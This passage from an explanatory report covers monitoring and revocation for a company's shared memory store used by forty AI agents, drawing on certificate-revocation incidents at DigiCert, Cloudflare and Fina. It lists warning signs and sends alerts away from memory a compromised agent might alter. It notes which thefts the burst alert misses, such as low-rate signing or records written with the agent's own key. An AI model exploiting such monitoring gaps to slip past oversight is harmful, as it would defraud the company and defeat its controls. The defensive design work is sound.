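DigiCert took 20 hours to list the certificates and notify their owners, partly because the only team with access to the data was not readily available. Some customers mistook the email for phishing. Most customers did not automate certificate replacement, and some of those that did still could not meet the deadline.

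DigiCert had planned to refuse all delays, so it had no procedure for judging requests. Once it allowed one exception, many other customers asked for one too, and its staff could not sort the urgent cases from the rest in time. One participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling anyone. That would have met the deadline but taken customers' websites offline without warning.

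### Who bears the cost of a revocation

A CA that revokes on time may lose customers, and the website of a customer that isn't ready stops working. If the CA delays, the risk falls mainly on the website's visitors, who have no contract with the CA and usually do not know that anything is wrong.

Browser makers can change this, because a CA has little to sell if browsers reject its certificates. They used that power against Symantec. In 2024, Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust because of concerns about its compliance, as Cloudflare notes. But distrust is too drastic a penalty for a single late revocation. Chrome's staff told DigiCert that they had no authority to grant exceptions, but that the delay alone was not cause for enforcement. A CA can therefore expect to get away with an occasional delay, but not with a long record of delays.

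### What a memory monitor should look for

The company's monitor has an easier job than a web monitor because it reads only one organisation's log. It can also confirm that it has every entry by recomputing the top hash in the latest checkpoint. A domain owner who searches a web monitor can't confirm in this way that the results are complete.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | Who should receive the alert |
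|---|---|---|
| An unexpected writer, such as the research agent changing payment rules | The agent has a new task | The agent's owner and the security officer on duty |
| A burst of records signed with one key | A large project | The agent's owner and the security officer on duty |
| A new arrival signed with a retired key | The agent was offline when its key changed | The security officer on duty, at any hour |
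| A deletion that nobody requested | A scheduled clean-up | The owner of the deleted record and the security officer on duty |

The officer on duty must have the authority to suspend a key at once. Alerts should go to a person by phone or message, not into the shared memory, where a compromised agent might alter them. If only the employee who runs the log receives them, that employee can ignore alerts about their own fraud. Reports from outsiders should also go to the officer on duty, so that nobody files them away as Cloudflare's staff did.

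A burst alert would have helped with the stolen key. If the research agent's usual 105 records a day vary only by chance, the standard deviation is about √105, or 10, so an alert set at 150 records a day would almost never be false. A thief who signs another 105 a day would bring the total to 210 and trigger the alert on the first full day instead of going unnoticed for nineteen. But the alert would miss a thief who signs only 20 a day, which adds up to 380 records over nineteen days.

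Real workloads vary more, and lower thresholds bring more false alarms. Forty agents produce 14,600 daily totals a year. If honest work pushes 1% of those totals over the threshold, the officer gets 146 false alarms a year, nearly three a week. Cloudflare's experience suggests that people soon stop reading such alerts.

None of the four signs would reveal record A, because the research agent wrote it with its own key during normal work. To catch a record like this, the company needs a rule about content, such as an alert whenever a record gives an existing supplier a new account number.

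### Enforcement within and between companies

Inside the company, the store's operator can withhold a record from all forty agents without anyone's consent. The company also bears both the disruption of revoking and the risk of not revoking, although these may fall on different departments. The purchasing team, for example, might object to losing its summaries during a busy week. To avoid DigiCert's confusion, the company should decide in advance who can grant an exception and how soon it ends.

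Between companies, nobody yet plays the role that browser makers play for certificates. Suppose the credit agency finds that a software error has spoiled 500 of its ratings. Rechecking them would cost it $25,000. Leaving them in use would cost its customers an expected $100,000, but the agency would expect to pay only $5,000 in refunds. Revoking the ratings is better for the agency and its customers combined, but the agency expects to save $20,000 by keeping quiet.

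If the company stopped accepting the agency's key, it would lose all the agency's sound ratings, while the agency would lose only one customer. A contract can do more if its penalty for late revocation would cost the agency over $20,000. A customer can use the agency's log to prove when the agency revoked a rating, but not when it learned of the error. The contract should therefore count the time allowed for revocation from a customer's written report at the latest. DigiCert, for example, counted its 24 hours from when it had the list, not from its first public report.

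### A revocation drill

The company can find out how fast it really is by staging a false incident:

1. A test agent writes twenty records about an invented supplier, and a second test agent summarises them.
2. The company retires the first agent's key, then uses it to sign one more record. This should trigger an alert.
3. The officer on duty, who has had no warning, suspends the key, revokes the records and traces the summaries.
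4. A test program requests every record and summary through each of the forty agents' normal software until all of them refuse. It also tries cached copies and a restored backup.

Li and colleagues suggested a similar test for web monitors, in which CAs would regularly issue certificates for test domains and see whether the monitors found them.

The targets below are only suggestions. They assume the five-minute checkpoints and hourly revocation lists described earlier.

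| Interval to measure | A comparable time on the web | Target |
|---|---|---|
| From log entry to alert | Over 100 days for the oldest Fina certificate still valid in September 2025 | 15 minutes |
| From alert to a response by someone with authority | 30 hours from the first report to Cloudflare | 30 minutes |
| From response to revocation | 18 hours from Cloudflare's notice to Fina's last revocation | 10 minutes |
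| From revocation to refusal by the last agent | Not measured in these cases | 1 hour |
| From response to a full list of affected records and summaries | 20 hours at DigiCert | 4 hours |

The first four targets add up to 1 hour 55 minutes. At 105 records a day, a thief could sign about eight in that time, compared with 2,000 in nineteen days. The officer should suspend the key without waiting for the full list.

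The company should record the slowest agent's time, not the average, because a single agent with an old list can make a bad payment. It should hold some drills at weekends and when the staff who know the database best are away. At least once a year, it should send a test revocation to a partner that imports its records and check that the partner's staff don't mistake the notice for phishing.
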